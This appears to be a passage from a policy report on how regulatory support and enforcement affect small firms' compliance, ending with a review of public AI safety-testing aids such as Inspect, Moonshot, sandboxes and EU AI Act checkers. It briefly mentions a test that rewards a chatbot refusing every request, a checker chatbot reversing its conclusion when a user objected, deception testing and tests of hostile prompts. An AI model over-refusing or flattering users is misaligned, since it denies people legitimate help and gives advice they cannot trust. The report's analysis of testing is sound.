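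Products with certificates under the old rules could stay on sale for a few years while their manufacturers obtained new ones. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024.

These official counts measure delay, not how many products failed or left the market. Many of the devices covered by the 6,130 applications without a certificate were still on sale under old certificates. One certificate can also cover many devices, so the number of applications is not a count of products. The small number of applications was almost as worrying as the small number of certificates, because many manufacturers had not even applied.

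Evidence that companies withdraw products comes mainly from industry. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, companies reported that certification took 13 to 18 months, about twice as long as before, and more than half expected to drop some products. Small manufacturers had more trouble than large ones finding a notified body. Companies lobbying for more time have a reason to report such plans, and companies also drop old products that no longer sell. The EU's central device database did not become compulsory until 2026, so outsiders had no complete register for counting the products that disappeared.

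Public support was mostly guidance. In August 2022 the group that coordinates national device regulators urged notified bodies to reserve capacity for small manufacturers and to talk to them before they applied. Such advice can keep a firm from submitting an incomplete file, which wastes both the firm's time and the assessor's.

The bigger relief came in March 2023, when the EU extended the final deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. A manufacturer got the extra time only if it applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed an agreement with one by that September. The extension therefore helped firms that were waiting for an assessment but not those that had never applied for one. The American suspension of CMMC's outside assessments has no such condition.

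In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform that includes replacing the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews. Assessors would do fewer full renewals, which would give them more time for new products but fewer chances to discover that an old product no longer meets the rules.

Much of the backlog was products that had been on sale for years, so Europe could let them stay on the market while they waited. A new AI system would have no old certificate to rely on. If it needed an outside assessment before release, a similar queue would keep it off the market until the assessment was done.

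### A third of the apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations use personal data. The most serious breaches can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An app developer has to work out what the law requires and change its product to match, but it doesn't need an assessor's approval before launch.

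Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps as they entered and left the Google Play store between 2016 and 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the law, and find that the number of new apps fell by about half in the following quarters.

They then built a model of what users want from apps and when developers find it worthwhile to launch one. They estimate that, in the long run, the GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit users get from apps by about a third.

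The estimate of lost benefits depends heavily on whether developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose 1,000 new apps normally appear each quarter and ten become hits. If developers can spot the hits, a law that halves the number of launches might remove only apps that would have failed, and users would still get all ten hits. If nobody can tell, halving the launches also halves the hits, to five. Janssen and colleagues argue that success is very hard to predict, and that the missing launches therefore included apps people would have valued.

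The study's evidence is weaker on the quality of the apps that left. Removing an app that nobody had opened for two years counts as an exit, although it harmed almost no one. Other apps may have depended on data their developers had no right to collect, and removing those served the law's purpose. The study measures what users lost when apps left, but not the value of the privacy they gained.

The cause is also less certain because the store had no large group of clearly unaffected apps for comparison, since the GDPR applied to any developer with users in the EU. In August 2018, Google also began requiring new apps to support a recent version of Android. Some hobbyists may have given up because of that requirement, or because of both sets of rules together.

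Even with these doubts, the change is too large to dismiss, and it shows how easily people abandon a product that earns almost nothing. A hobbyist whose app brings in €50 a year might remove it rather than spend an evening reading about data protection. The twelve-person hiring firm has far more to lose, so it should be much less likely to exit than an app developer. In AI, a free model or chatbot that someone maintains in their spare time is a closer parallel to these apps.

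### Why the small firms fell short

A small firm may have failed to comply because of cost, a shortage of assessors, unclear requirements or weak enforcement. The importance of each cause differs among the three cases.

| | Defence contractors | Medical devices | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High, though partly for overdue security work | High, especially for products with few sales | Probably decisive for apps that earned little |
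| Shortage of assessors | Expected, but outside assessment never became general | Clear, with long waits | Not relevant |
| Unclear requirements | Yes, in how officials mark information | Some, especially early on | Plausible, but the study can't separate it from cost |
| Weak enforcement | Probably the main reason that poor security lasted so long | Minor, since a device needs a certificate to stay on sale | Can't explain why apps left |

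Defence contractors had security gaps for years before anyone had to hire an assessor, so a shortage of assessors can't have caused them. The contractors had promised to meet the security requirements, but the department seldom checked. A small firm would be tempted to leave requirements unmet because meeting them is expensive, and cost became the main complaint once the department threatened to check.

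The medical-device case is the best evidence that a shortage of assessors can prevent compliance on its own. A manufacturer could have the money, understand the rules and submit a complete application, and still have no certificate a year later. Neither a higher fine nor a grant would have helped that manufacturer. If assessors can handle 1,000 applications a year and 3,000 firms apply, paying every firm's fee will still produce only 1,000 assessments, probably at a higher price.

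## Does help from a regulator raise compliance in other fields?

Many small firms break rules because they misunderstand them. Stafford (2011), in *Do 'Carrots' Work?*, gives an example from New Hampshire, where fewer than half of the businesses that produced hazardous waste met the training requirements. State officials blamed a common but mistaken assumption that the general workplace-safety training businesses already gave their staff also counted as training in handling waste. A phone call could have corrected this mistake without punishing the firms with a fine.

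Regulators of workplace safety, pollution and tax have offered this kind of help for years, and economists have measured some of the results. The best studies suggest that help raises compliance modestly, mainly among smaller firms and where the regulator can tell them exactly what to do. Almost everyone in these studies also faced some risk of an inspection or a penalty, so the findings don't show what help would achieve without that risk.

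### The firms that ask for help

Most assistance is voluntary, and the firms that ask for it differ from those that don't. Simply comparing the two groups can make a useless programme look effective or a useful one look harmful.

Imagine 200 small firms, 100 well run and 100 struggling. Without help, 80% of the well-run firms comply and 40% of the struggling ones do. The regulator has enough advisers to help 60 firms. The table shows what a researcher would find in three situations.

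| Which 60 firms get help | True effect of the help | Compliance with help | Compliance without help | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 well-run, 10 struggling | None | 73% | 54% | +19 points |
| 10 well-run, 50 struggling | +10 points | 57% | 66% | −9 points |
| 30 of each, chosen by lot | +10 points | 70% | 60% | +10 points |

Only the lottery correctly measures the effect of a regulator's help. In the first row, conscientious firms sign up for advice that has no effect, and because they comply more often anyway, the advice seems to work. In the second, firms in trouble ask for help and comply more often after getting it, but still less often than firms that never needed it, so the help seems to do harm.

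Comparing each firm with its own past doesn't solve the problem. Injuries at a workplace usually fall back after a bad year, whether or not anyone visits. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), testimony to the US Congress, describes a similar problem in a voluntary scheme run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a firm can join and stay only if its injury rate is below average. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the scheme's methods and the methods do nothing. After two years, some firms will have had fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join, so every member will seem to have improved since it adopted the methods.

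### What an inspection does

The strongest workplace-safety evidence concerns enforcement. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (*Science*, 2012) matched each of 409 inspected firms with an uninspected firm in the same industry and region. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees, with an average of 34.

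After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the matched firms, and injury costs fell by 26%. The true effects could be much smaller, because the 95% confidence intervals reach down to about 2% and 8%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers examined. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own logs. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs, which can make injuries seem to rise after a visit.

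Inspections don't seem to have driven firms out of business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had disappeared, a difference that chance could explain. The estimated effect on sales is close to zero, but the range runs from a loss of 8.4% to a gain of 8.8%, so the study could have missed a moderate loss.

Levine told Congress that the study had the "gold standard" design of a randomised trial. The US Department of Labor's review rates the study's evidence only as "moderate", and that rating is better justified. Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers chose the comparison firms because they had no list of the firms in the draw. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip a firm, so the comparison group may include firms the agency picked but did not visit. In the study's favour, injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before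 the inspections.

The same three researchers later ran a larger trial of a federal programme that targeted workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. *Sending a Message* (Short, Toffel and colleagues, 2026) cites their research on OSHA as showing that choosing different workplaces could improve the results. This matters to small regulators, which can visit only a few of the firms they cover.

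The California results support enforcement, and they are based on injuries rather than paperwork. But inspectors do more than threaten fines. Levine lists three ways a visit could have raised compliance: the firm fixed a problem the inspector had cited, it learned something from the inspector, or its managers became more aware of safety. Learning from an inspector is close to getting free advice, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the fear of a fine.

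### Advice without a threat

Washington State's agency inspects employers and can penalise them, but it also sends consultants, without the threat of a penalty, to employers who ask for help. The state's researchers have compared injury claims after each kind of visit. Baggs, Silverstein and Foley (2003) made an early comparison in *Workplace health and safety regulations*, which Levine lists among the papers in which inspections predicted a decline in injuries.

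*OSHA Enforcement Activity Reduces Claims Incidence Rate* (2014), a follow-up study from the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries, matched visits from 1999 to 2008 with claims from stable firms that had one location and at least ten full-time employees. It links inspections to a fall of about 4% in the claims incidence rate. On its web page *Effectiveness of compliance activities*, the department calls the results strong evidence that both inspections and consultations reduce claims and costs. The department is judging its own visits, although the researchers had far more visits to study than in any single year.

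The changes look much larger over shorter periods. According to Safety and Health Magazine's *Inspections, consultations continue to drive down workers’ comp rates in Washington state*, claims rates at fixed sites fell by 30% after a consultation and by 3.1% without a visit. At small fixed sites, they fell by 58.2% after a consultation. In industries without fixed sites, such as construction, claims rates fell by 36.7% after an inspection and rose by 5.8% without a visit.

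This evidence doesn't show that a consultant can halve the injuries at a small workplace. An employer that asks for a consultation has already decided to do something about safety. It may also be asking because it just had a bad year, and its injuries would then probably have fallen anyway. Small numbers also exaggerate the change, since a workplace with two claims one year and one the next has halved its rate. The ranking of the two kinds of visit varies too. The magazine reports that over the whole period since 1999, enforcement had the largest effect at fixed sites, with an average decline of 12.6%.

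Washington State's consultations may well prevent injuries, and the state measures the right outcome. But its figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the advice, because employers who ask for advice may already differ from those who don't.

### Hazardous waste and the size of the firm

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) helps businesses comply through site visits, workshops and written guides, which it calls compliance assistance. How much it relies on this help has depended on politics. The agency's 2003 strategic plan, under President George W. Bush, listed assistance first among its ways of raising compliance. President Barack Obama proposed ending the separate funding for assistance in his budget for 2012. As far as Stafford could tell, neither decision was based on an evaluation of whether the help worked.

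She used data on 348,838 businesses that produced hazardous waste to test whether those in regions with more assistance visits in 2006 had fewer violations in 2007. This avoids the worst of the selection problem, because she measured how much help the EPA's regional office supplied rather than which businesses accepted it.

A second problem was that a violation appears in the records only if an inspector finds it, and inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble. In 2007 they visited 38% of the large producers in Stafford's data, but only 3.6% of the small and 2% of the very small ones. She therefore estimated together how likely each business was to be inspected and how likely it was to be breaking the rules.

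Among small producers, those that generate 100 to 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, help was associated with better compliance. When a region had about two more assistance visits for every 1,000 regulated facilities, a typical small producer's chance of a violation was 1.7 percentage points lower, down from roughly 19%. Large producers showed no benefit, perhaps because they don't need the help or need a different kind.

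More enforcement also raised compliance. Across producers of all sizes, 18 more state inspections per 1,000 facilities reduced the chance of a violation by about 1.5 percentage points, while two more assistance visits per 1,000 reduced it by 0.7 points. The second figure probably overstates the effect of the visits themselves, making each one look about four times as effective as an inspection. A fall of 0.7 points would mean seven fewer violators per 1,000 facilities, and two visits are unlikely to have brought seven businesses into compliance. Regions with more visits probably also offered other kinds of help, or differed in ways the data didn't capture.

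The estimate also calls for caution because it depends on only ten levels of assistance, one for each EPA regional office. The office responsible for Colorado, Utah and four neighbouring states made 1,466 visits per 100,000 facilities. The next most active made 256, and six of the ten made fewer than 32. Stafford reports that the results hold even without the leading region's roughly 1,500 visits to car-repair shops. But the findings in favour of assistance are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. They also cover a single year, so they would miss any benefit that took longer to appear.

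Stafford found that state assistance programmes had no clear effect on violations, but could record only whether a state environmental agency's website described a programme in 2010. A telephone hotline therefore counted the same as a team of advisers.

### Working out what you owe

Tax authorities can also choose between checking people and helping them, and a laboratory experiment can vary the two separately. *Taxpayer Services and Tax Compliance* (Alm, Jones and McKee, 2007) reports an experiment that compared information programmes with tougher enforcement.

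In *Taxpayer information assistance services and tax compliance behavior*, Alm, Cherry and colleagues (2010) asked participants to decide whether to file a tax return and how much to report, knowing they might face an audit. The researchers made the tax owed harder to calculate, then provided information that made it easier. Uncertainty about the tax owed reduced both filing and accurate reporting. The information made participants more likely to file, and those who filed reported more of what they owed.

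Failing to file a tax return resembles a developer not attempting a required safety evaluation, while filing a false return resembles submitting a dishonest evaluation. In the laboratory, the same help reduced both non-filing and false filing.

The researchers controlled who received the information, so selection is much less of a worry than in Washington. One weakness is that the participants were playing for small sums, with no business to run and no accountant to ask. The information was also useful because there was a correct amount of tax for each participant to report. In *Some Effects of Tax Information Services Reliability and Availability on Tax Reporting*, Vossler, McKee and Jones studied services that are less reliable or harder to reach. They expected audits and penalties to remain a primary tool of tax authorities, with information as a complement.

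### The strongest evidence against a gentle approach

American contractors who renovate homes built before 1978 must be certified in lead-safe work, because sanding old paint can spread poisonous dust. Certification is fairly easy. A firm applies online, describes its business and declares that its workers have the right training. Only about 3% of the California contractors who probably needed a certificate had one. The EPA had been conducting about 1,100 lead-paint inspections a year nationwide, enough to reach less than 0.5% of renovators.

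Short and colleagues worked with the agency's regional office on a trial of 25,000 California contractors without a current certificate. They divided the contractors at random into five groups of 5,000. In January 2023 the office sent a letter to four of the groups and nothing to the fifth. Every letter explained the rule and how to get certified, and three versions added a short passage:

- a warning that the EPA prioritises inspections of uncertified firms and that many of the firms it inspects end up paying penalties
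- news that the retailer Home Depot now hires only certified contractors for work on older homes
- an appeal to protect customers, employees and the community from lead

The table shows the share of contractors who had obtained a certificate four months later.

| Letter | All contractors | Never certified before | Earlier certificate had lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Information only | 4.0% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
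| Information and warning | 4.8% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Information and business opportunity | 2.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Information and moral appeal | 3.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% |

The warning did best overall, although the agency hadn't added any inspections. Among contractors who had never held a certificate, it raised the rate by 50% compared with information alone. The friendlier additions did no better than plain information, and the business message did clearly worse. Perhaps contractors who didn't want to work for Home Depot decided the letter didn't concern them. Short and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't abandon punitive tools for cooperative ones.

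However, plain information accounts for more than four-fifths of the warning letter's gain in the same figures. Compared with no letter, the warning letter produced 227 more certificates, and the information letter produced 189 more. For contractors whose certificates had lapsed, a warning produced no detectable gain over a reminder.

This reply also has a weakness, because the information letter came on EPA letterhead and mentioned possible penalties, though without emphasis. Any letter might have alarmed a contractor who thought the agency had never heard of him. So no group in the trial received help without a hint of enforcement. The trial is good evidence that an explicit warning works better than information, at least for newcomers, but it doesn't show that information is useless.

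More than 95% of contractors did nothing even after the warning. Some may not have needed a certificate, since the researchers inferred from licence categories who was likely to do work the rule covers. The warning may also become less effective if contractors learn that inspections are still rare.

The trial counted certificates, and a contractor could have filled in the form, declared that his workers had the training and gone on sanding as before. Another randomised trial that Short and colleagues cite came closer to measuring harm, because it tracked whether facilities kept their wastewater discharges within legal limits. Facilities complied better after receiving a letter that compared their discharges with those of similar facilities.

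### Help and penalties together

The earlier model of a firm's decision predicts that help and penalties should reinforce each other, because a fine gives a firm more reason to try to comply when it is likely to succeed. Stafford tested this prediction and found mixed results. For very small producers, those below 100 kilograms a month, assistance was more effective in states with higher penalties. Taken at face value, her estimates imply that more assistance lowered violations in this group wherever the average penalty exceeded just over a third of the group's mean. But for large producers, and for all producers together, assistance looked less effective where penalties were higher. She concludes that the data give little support to theories that assistance and penalties work best together.

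*Effect of Cooperative Enforcement Strategies on Wastewater Management* (Raff and Earnhart, 2018) found that a more cooperative approach weakened the effect of the more severe forms of enforcement. A plausible reason is that polluters used to negotiating don't take a sudden threat seriously.

Cooperation in this sense describes how a regulator treats firms in general, including how flexible it is about violations. It differs from help, since a strict regulator can still run a free advice line. In *Extent of Cooperative Enforcement*, Earnhart and Glicksman (2015) used a survey of facilities' relationships with their regulators. Facilities with a more cooperative relationship generally audited themselves more often, although those that described the relationship as completely fair did so less often. Selection may also contribute to the link between cooperation and auditing, because a well-run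 facility is likely both to audit itself and to get on with its regulator.

The table sorts the main findings by the question they answer.

| Question | Evidence | What it measured | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does more help raise compliance if enforcement stays the same? | Stafford | Violations | Yes for small producers, but not for large ones |
| | Alm and colleagues | Filing and reporting in a laboratory | Yes |
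| | Washington's consultations | Injury claims | Probably, but selection may explain much of it |
| Does more enforcement raise compliance if help stays the same? | Levine and colleagues | Injury claims | Yes |
| | Stafford | Violations | Yes overall |
| Does help work better with a threat behind it? | Short and colleagues | Certificates | Yes for newcomers, but not for lapsed firms |
| | Stafford | Violations | Only for very small producers |

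All of these studies tested help where firms or taxpayers also faced some threat of enforcement. Stafford's businesses could be inspected, the taxpayers in the laboratory could be audited, and a Washington employer that never asks for a consultant may still be inspected. The evidence for assistance therefore applies best to a mandate that is enforced at least occasionally. It applies much less to South Korea's law during its year without fines, or to New York City's hiring law as the city first enforced it.

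Help can also weaken enforcement by replacing it. Stafford found that very small producers were less likely to be inspected in states with their own assistance programmes, although federal help had no such effect. If a state agency pays for advisers by cutting inspectors, it helps the firms that already wanted to comply but takes away the other firms' main reason to try. Short and colleagues also point to research suggesting that even well-meaning firms may stop complying if they see competitors break the rules without punishment.

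### Being told what to do

Some small firms know that a rule exists and want to follow it, but can't work out how. Fairman and Yapp (2005) found this among small food businesses, which struggled to meet a general duty to control hazards until somebody told them what to do in their own kitchens. Short and colleagues cite the study to support the view that compliance improves when regulators give clear, consistent and practical information.

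South Korea's duty to keep a risk-management plan for high-impact AI is similarly general. China's filing standard is far more specific, since it fixes the number of test questions and sets a 90% pass mark. The twelve-person hiring firm would probably find a rule like China's easier to follow. But a firm that only follows instructions may miss a hazard that isn't on the list, just as a cook might throw out the old milk an inspector pointed to and keep the old cream.

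An adviser can tell people how to comply only if the right answer is known. The EPA knew which form a contractor had to complete, and the tax authority in the laboratory could help participants work out what they owed. An adviser could also help a firm calculate impact ratios for hiring software, because the city's rules set the formula. Tests for dangerous capabilities have no comparable formula, so a government adviser might recommend the same inadequate test to fifty small developers.

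## What public support for AI safety testing exists, and does it work?

Governments outside China offer AI developers free testing software, advice on the law, introductions to testing firms, supervised trials (known as sandboxes) and laboratory space. Some of this help clearly makes testing cheaper. But as far as the public record shows, no programme has measured whether its help makes developers more likely to comply with a mandate. Most programmes count their users or describe what participants learned. The best-known estimate of a sandbox's effect comes from British finance and concerns how much money firms raised.

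### Free software for people who can already test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, released a free testing toolkit called Inspect in May 2024. A test has three main parts, according to the institute's *Inspect*: a dataset of questions and correct answers, a solver that puts each question to the model, and a scorer that grades the reply. In one introductory example, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry, and the model has to say where she will look for it. A second model compares the reply with the correct answer, "pantry". Inspect saves the results in a log, so a colleague can check the grading.

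To use Inspect, a developer needs an access key for the model and some knowledge of Python and the command line. Most software firms have those skills. Deciding which questions would reveal a danger is harder, and users have to do that themselves unless a ready-made test fits. A companion library offers more than 200 ready-made tests, on subjects such as coding, reasoning and behaviour.

The best evidence that Inspect saves work comes from specialists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, gave up its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect. Apollo said Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and more than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect. But Apollo and METR could already run difficult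 evaluations, so their experience is weak evidence of how much Inspect would help a firm that has never run one.

The institute also acknowledges that software isn't enough. Serious evaluation also requires a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to track calls to model providers, and computing power. Teams usually build these from scratch and rarely document them. In June 2026 the institute therefore published its own methods and some of the code behind them as a free "playbook". A small developer could use parts of it, but would need someone to set them up and maintain them.

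Free tests also need maintenance. A London non-profit now maintains the ready-made library and accepts new code only from contributors it has already approved, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. A firm that finds a faulty test can report it and send its logs, but it may have to wait for the repair or fix the test on its own.

### From choosing a test to reading a grade

Singapore's Project Moonshot is easier for a beginner because it has a web interface. It comes from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy. Suppose the twelve-person hiring firm has built a career-advice chatbot and wants to know how it handles requests for private information. The steps below follow the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*:

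1. The firm selects its chatbot in Moonshot and enters an access key.
2. It chooses the "Data Disclosure" set of tests.
3. It enters a second key, for GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that will judge the chatbot's answers.
4. It names the run, chooses how many prompts to send and starts the test.
5. It reads a grade from A to E, and can download a report or a file with every prompt, answer and judgement.

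The set contains one test of 100 prompts, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*. In one sample prompt, a user argues that because security experts guess passwords, he may do the same to open some protected files. The chatbot should refuse. Moonshot converts the share of prompts the chatbot refuses into a grade. In a worked example from the Foundation's *Components of Moonshot*, a score of 50% earns a C.

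Someone at the firm could finish these steps in an afternoon without knowing what the grade means. To save money, the firm might send only 20 prompts. A chatbot that refuses 80% of such requests in the long run would then score 90% or more by luck about one time in five. With all 100 prompts, it would score that high less than 1% of the time.

A chatbot that refused every request would also get the top score, because this test, unlike China's, sets no limit on refusing legitimate questions. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), the voluntary guide that accompanies Moonshot, tells developers to check separately whether an application is too cautious, but the firm would have to know it needed this second check.

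The biggest risk is that the firm reads too much into an A. The sample prompt tests whether the chatbot will help somebody break into files, not whether it would show one job seeker another's CV. IMDA warns in its guide that generic public tests can't cover such leaks, because the sensitive data at risk depends on what each application can access. The firm would have to write its own prompts, perhaps ones that try to extract a fictional applicant's CV planted in the system.

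The guide would help the firm even less with its main product, the ranking software. It recommends no benchmark for biased decisions, since each use has its own definition of fairness, but it does explain two methods. In parity testing, the firm compares results across groups, much as New York City's auditors do. In perturbation testing, it changes one detail, such as the applicant's name or age, and checks whether the ranking changes. Both methods are sound, but neither supplies the realistic applications the firm would need.

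IMDA says there is no universal pass mark for applications. A medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than a chatbot that answers general customer enquiries, so each organisation must set its own threshold. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the firm.

Moonshot also includes 100 prompts that test whether a model's answers would enable or encourage someone to make weapons that kill indiscriminately. Anthropic's trial measured how much better people planned with the model, which no automatic set of prompts can measure. Tools like these make it easier to try to comply, but they make success more likely only where a ready-made test matches the requirement.

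### Advice on the law

The EU's AI Act Service Desk, which the European Commission opened in October 2025, helps firms with an earlier step, finding out what the Act requires. Firms can send questions through an online form, and specialists who work with the Commission's AI Office reply. The website also has a searchable version of the Act and a compliance checker, a questionnaire firms can use to see which rules probably apply to them. Nobody seems to have studied whether the answers change what firms do.

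*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* started with 45 tools found through web searches, GitHub, LinkedIn and the store for custom versions of ChatGPT. It kept 12 that anyone could use and that had some popularity, made an actual assessment and relied on the final text of the Act. Only one, the European Commission's, comes from a public authority. Companies run six, non-profits two, academics two and an independent developer one.

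The researchers checked which of 18 articles in the Act each tool covered. The table shows some of the results.

| Subject of the article | Checkers that cover it (of 12) | Commission's checker |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 10 | Yes |
| Whether a system is high-risk | 10 | Yes |
| General duties of providers | 6 | Yes |
| Risk management | 5 | No |
| Data quality and governance | 5 | No |
| Technical documentation | 5 | No |
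| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 | No |

The hiring firm could therefore learn from the Commission's checker that its product is high-risk and that it has duties as a provider. The checker wouldn't take the firm through the article on accuracy and robustness, the one closest to a safety evaluation. This is a limit of its purpose more than a fault, because a short questionnaire can classify products but can't inspect test results. The two academic tools examine documents or benchmark results but don't classify the product.

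The researchers ran six invented cases, one of them a provider of CV-screening software, through the eight checkers that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may" or "likely". The Commission's checker was second worst, at 83%. Counting words is a crude test, since a careful lawyer hedges too, but the reports also often left out which missing fact would settle the question. The Commission's reports also contained no practical instructions.

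Some answers were wrong. One company's checker treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns police use in public places. A chatbot built on ChatGPT classified the same system as prohibited when it used an older model and, correctly, as high-risk when it used a newer one. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its conclusion after the user objected.

None of the 12 checkers visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. A firm that wanted to avoid the Act's high-risk duties could reword its answers until a checker classified its product as low-risk, then keep the report as evidence of diligence. The study doesn't show how often this happens, and it gives no error rate because the researchers didn't try to establish the correct legal answer for every output. They recommend using the checkers only for initial orientation,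 which seems right.

Demand is high, with one non-profit's checker receiving an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. A mistake in a popular checker could mislead far more firms than one bad adviser could.

### A testing firm as a partner

In February 2025, Singapore also began its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the participants came from Singapore and eight other places. Each pair worked on an existing application, so the pilot mostly covered products already in use rather than unreleased ones.

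Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) says human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The Moonshot example suggests the same, because the software can send the prompts and count the refusals, but somebody has to decide whether those prompts are the right ones.

The pilot became a permanent sandbox in July 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the sandbox's aims as making generative AI easier to adopt, informing testing standards and helping a market for AI testing grow, but doesn't include compliance with a mandate.

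In one sandbox case, the specialist testing firm Dynamo AI examined Fourtitude.asia's customer-service chatbot for false answers, data leaks, undesirable content and resistance to hostile prompts. The AI Verify Foundation reports that the tests also covered religious, racial and political sensitivities, and remarks about royalty. A standard set of prompts would probably have missed some of these. The two companies concluded that a developer can't simply copy another product's content filters.

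According to *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance* (Galvez, 2026), the sandbox included sensitive applications in healthcare, recruitment and services involving minors by May 2026. The recruitment tools are the most relevant to the hiring firm, which could learn more from a competitor's test plan than from general guidance.

It is unclear how much time the help takes. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports more than 100 participants, 33 companies and "hundreds of hours" in the pilot. Divided among 17 pairs, 200 hours would be about 12 each, or a couple of days of one person's time at a small firm, while 900 hours would be about 53 each, or more than a week.

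The sandbox's terms should eventually produce better figures. According to the AI Verify Foundation, participants record the risks they considered, their tests, the scores they treated as good or bad, practical difficulties such as cost, and the effort each side put in. They publish only limited details, without the test results, so outsiders can learn how a pair tested a product but not whether it passed or improved.

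These case studies are still the best evidence here that public support can lead to better testing. The companies volunteered, so they were probably more interested in testing than average, and there was no comparison group. The scheme would also be hard to expand. The pilot produced 17 matches in about four months, or roughly 50 a year at that pace. If thousands of firms needed a specialist to meet a legal deadline, they would face the same kind of queue as Europe's medical-device makers. Singapore plans a scheme to recognise competent testers, which should help firms choose one but won't quickly add many more testers.

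### Trials under a regulator's supervision

Unlike Singapore's scheme, an EU regulatory sandbox gives firms some protection from fines. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox, alone or with other states, where a firm can develop and test a system under an official plan. If the firm follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, it won't be fined for breaking the Act during the trial. It remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

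Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing, although a regulator may recover exceptional costs. At the end, each participating firm receives a report on the work, which it can use as evidence in its conformity assessment. The authorities must count the report in the firm's favour, but it doesn't guarantee a pass. For the hiring firm, which will assess its own product, the regulator's opinion on its bias test could be more useful than the protection from fines.

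The timing makes the sandboxes less useful than they could be. Under the deal EU negotiators reached in May 2026, the deadline for opening them moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Regulators then have up to three months to decide on an application. If a country opens its sandbox on the deadline, a firm that applies that day might not get an answer until early November, a month before the high-risk duties begin on 2 December. Countries can open earlier, and Spain selected 12 high-risk systems for a trial in 2025, but that is a very small share of the products the Act will cover.

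The most careful evidence on whether sandboxes help small firms comes from the UK, where the Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) found that financial technology firms that tested products there raised about 15% more capital after entering than firms that hadn't entered. Their chance of raising any capital rose by about 50%, so a firm with a 10% chance of finding an investor in a given period would have about a 15% chance after entering.

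The regulator selected the firms, so the accepted ones may have been better to begin with. To reduce this problem, the researchers also compared firms that entered the sandbox early with firms that passed the same selection but entered later. The result held in this comparison and in another with similar firms that never entered. The researchers suggest that entry gave investors information about a firm's quality and reduced uncertainty about how the regulator would treat it.

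None of this measures compliance. An investor might treat a place in the sandbox as official approval, whether or not the firm later follows the rules. The investment could still help compliance indirectly, because a better-funded firm can hire a tester and has more to lose from a fine. The effect on investment may also be smaller for AI. Many financial firms need the regulator's authorisation before they can sell anything, so early contact with the regulator is very valuable. A firm that assesses its own hiring software needs no such authorisation, so its investors may care less about that contact.

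### Computers and laboratories

Since 2023 the EU and its member states have funded testing facilities for health, farming, manufacturing, and cities, with a budget of more than €220 million over five years. A start-up can test a weeding robot on a real field, for example. Small firms pay a reduced price, and the discount works like a grant that can only pay for testing. These facilities are most useful for products that need expensive equipment or a realistic physical setting. Hiring software needs neither, and none of the facilities covers recruitment.

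California's main promise of support is in SB 53, the same law that sets its duties for frontier AI developers. The law set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and development that serves the public. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, and California can build the cluster only if it finds the money. The cluster would do little for a firm with a simple product, whose computing bill for testing is small. It would be more useful to university researchers and others who test large models or long-running agents.

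The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) offers its most valuable help to a few large developers. Companies with voluntary agreements can have government specialists test a model before release, including for national security risks. Everyone else mainly gets publications, such as draft guidance on running automated benchmarks and CAISI's evaluations of some Chinese models. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also offers free testing software. A small developer can use these resources to learn how competent evaluations are done, but it would still have to evaluate its own model.

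### New York's centre checks the developers

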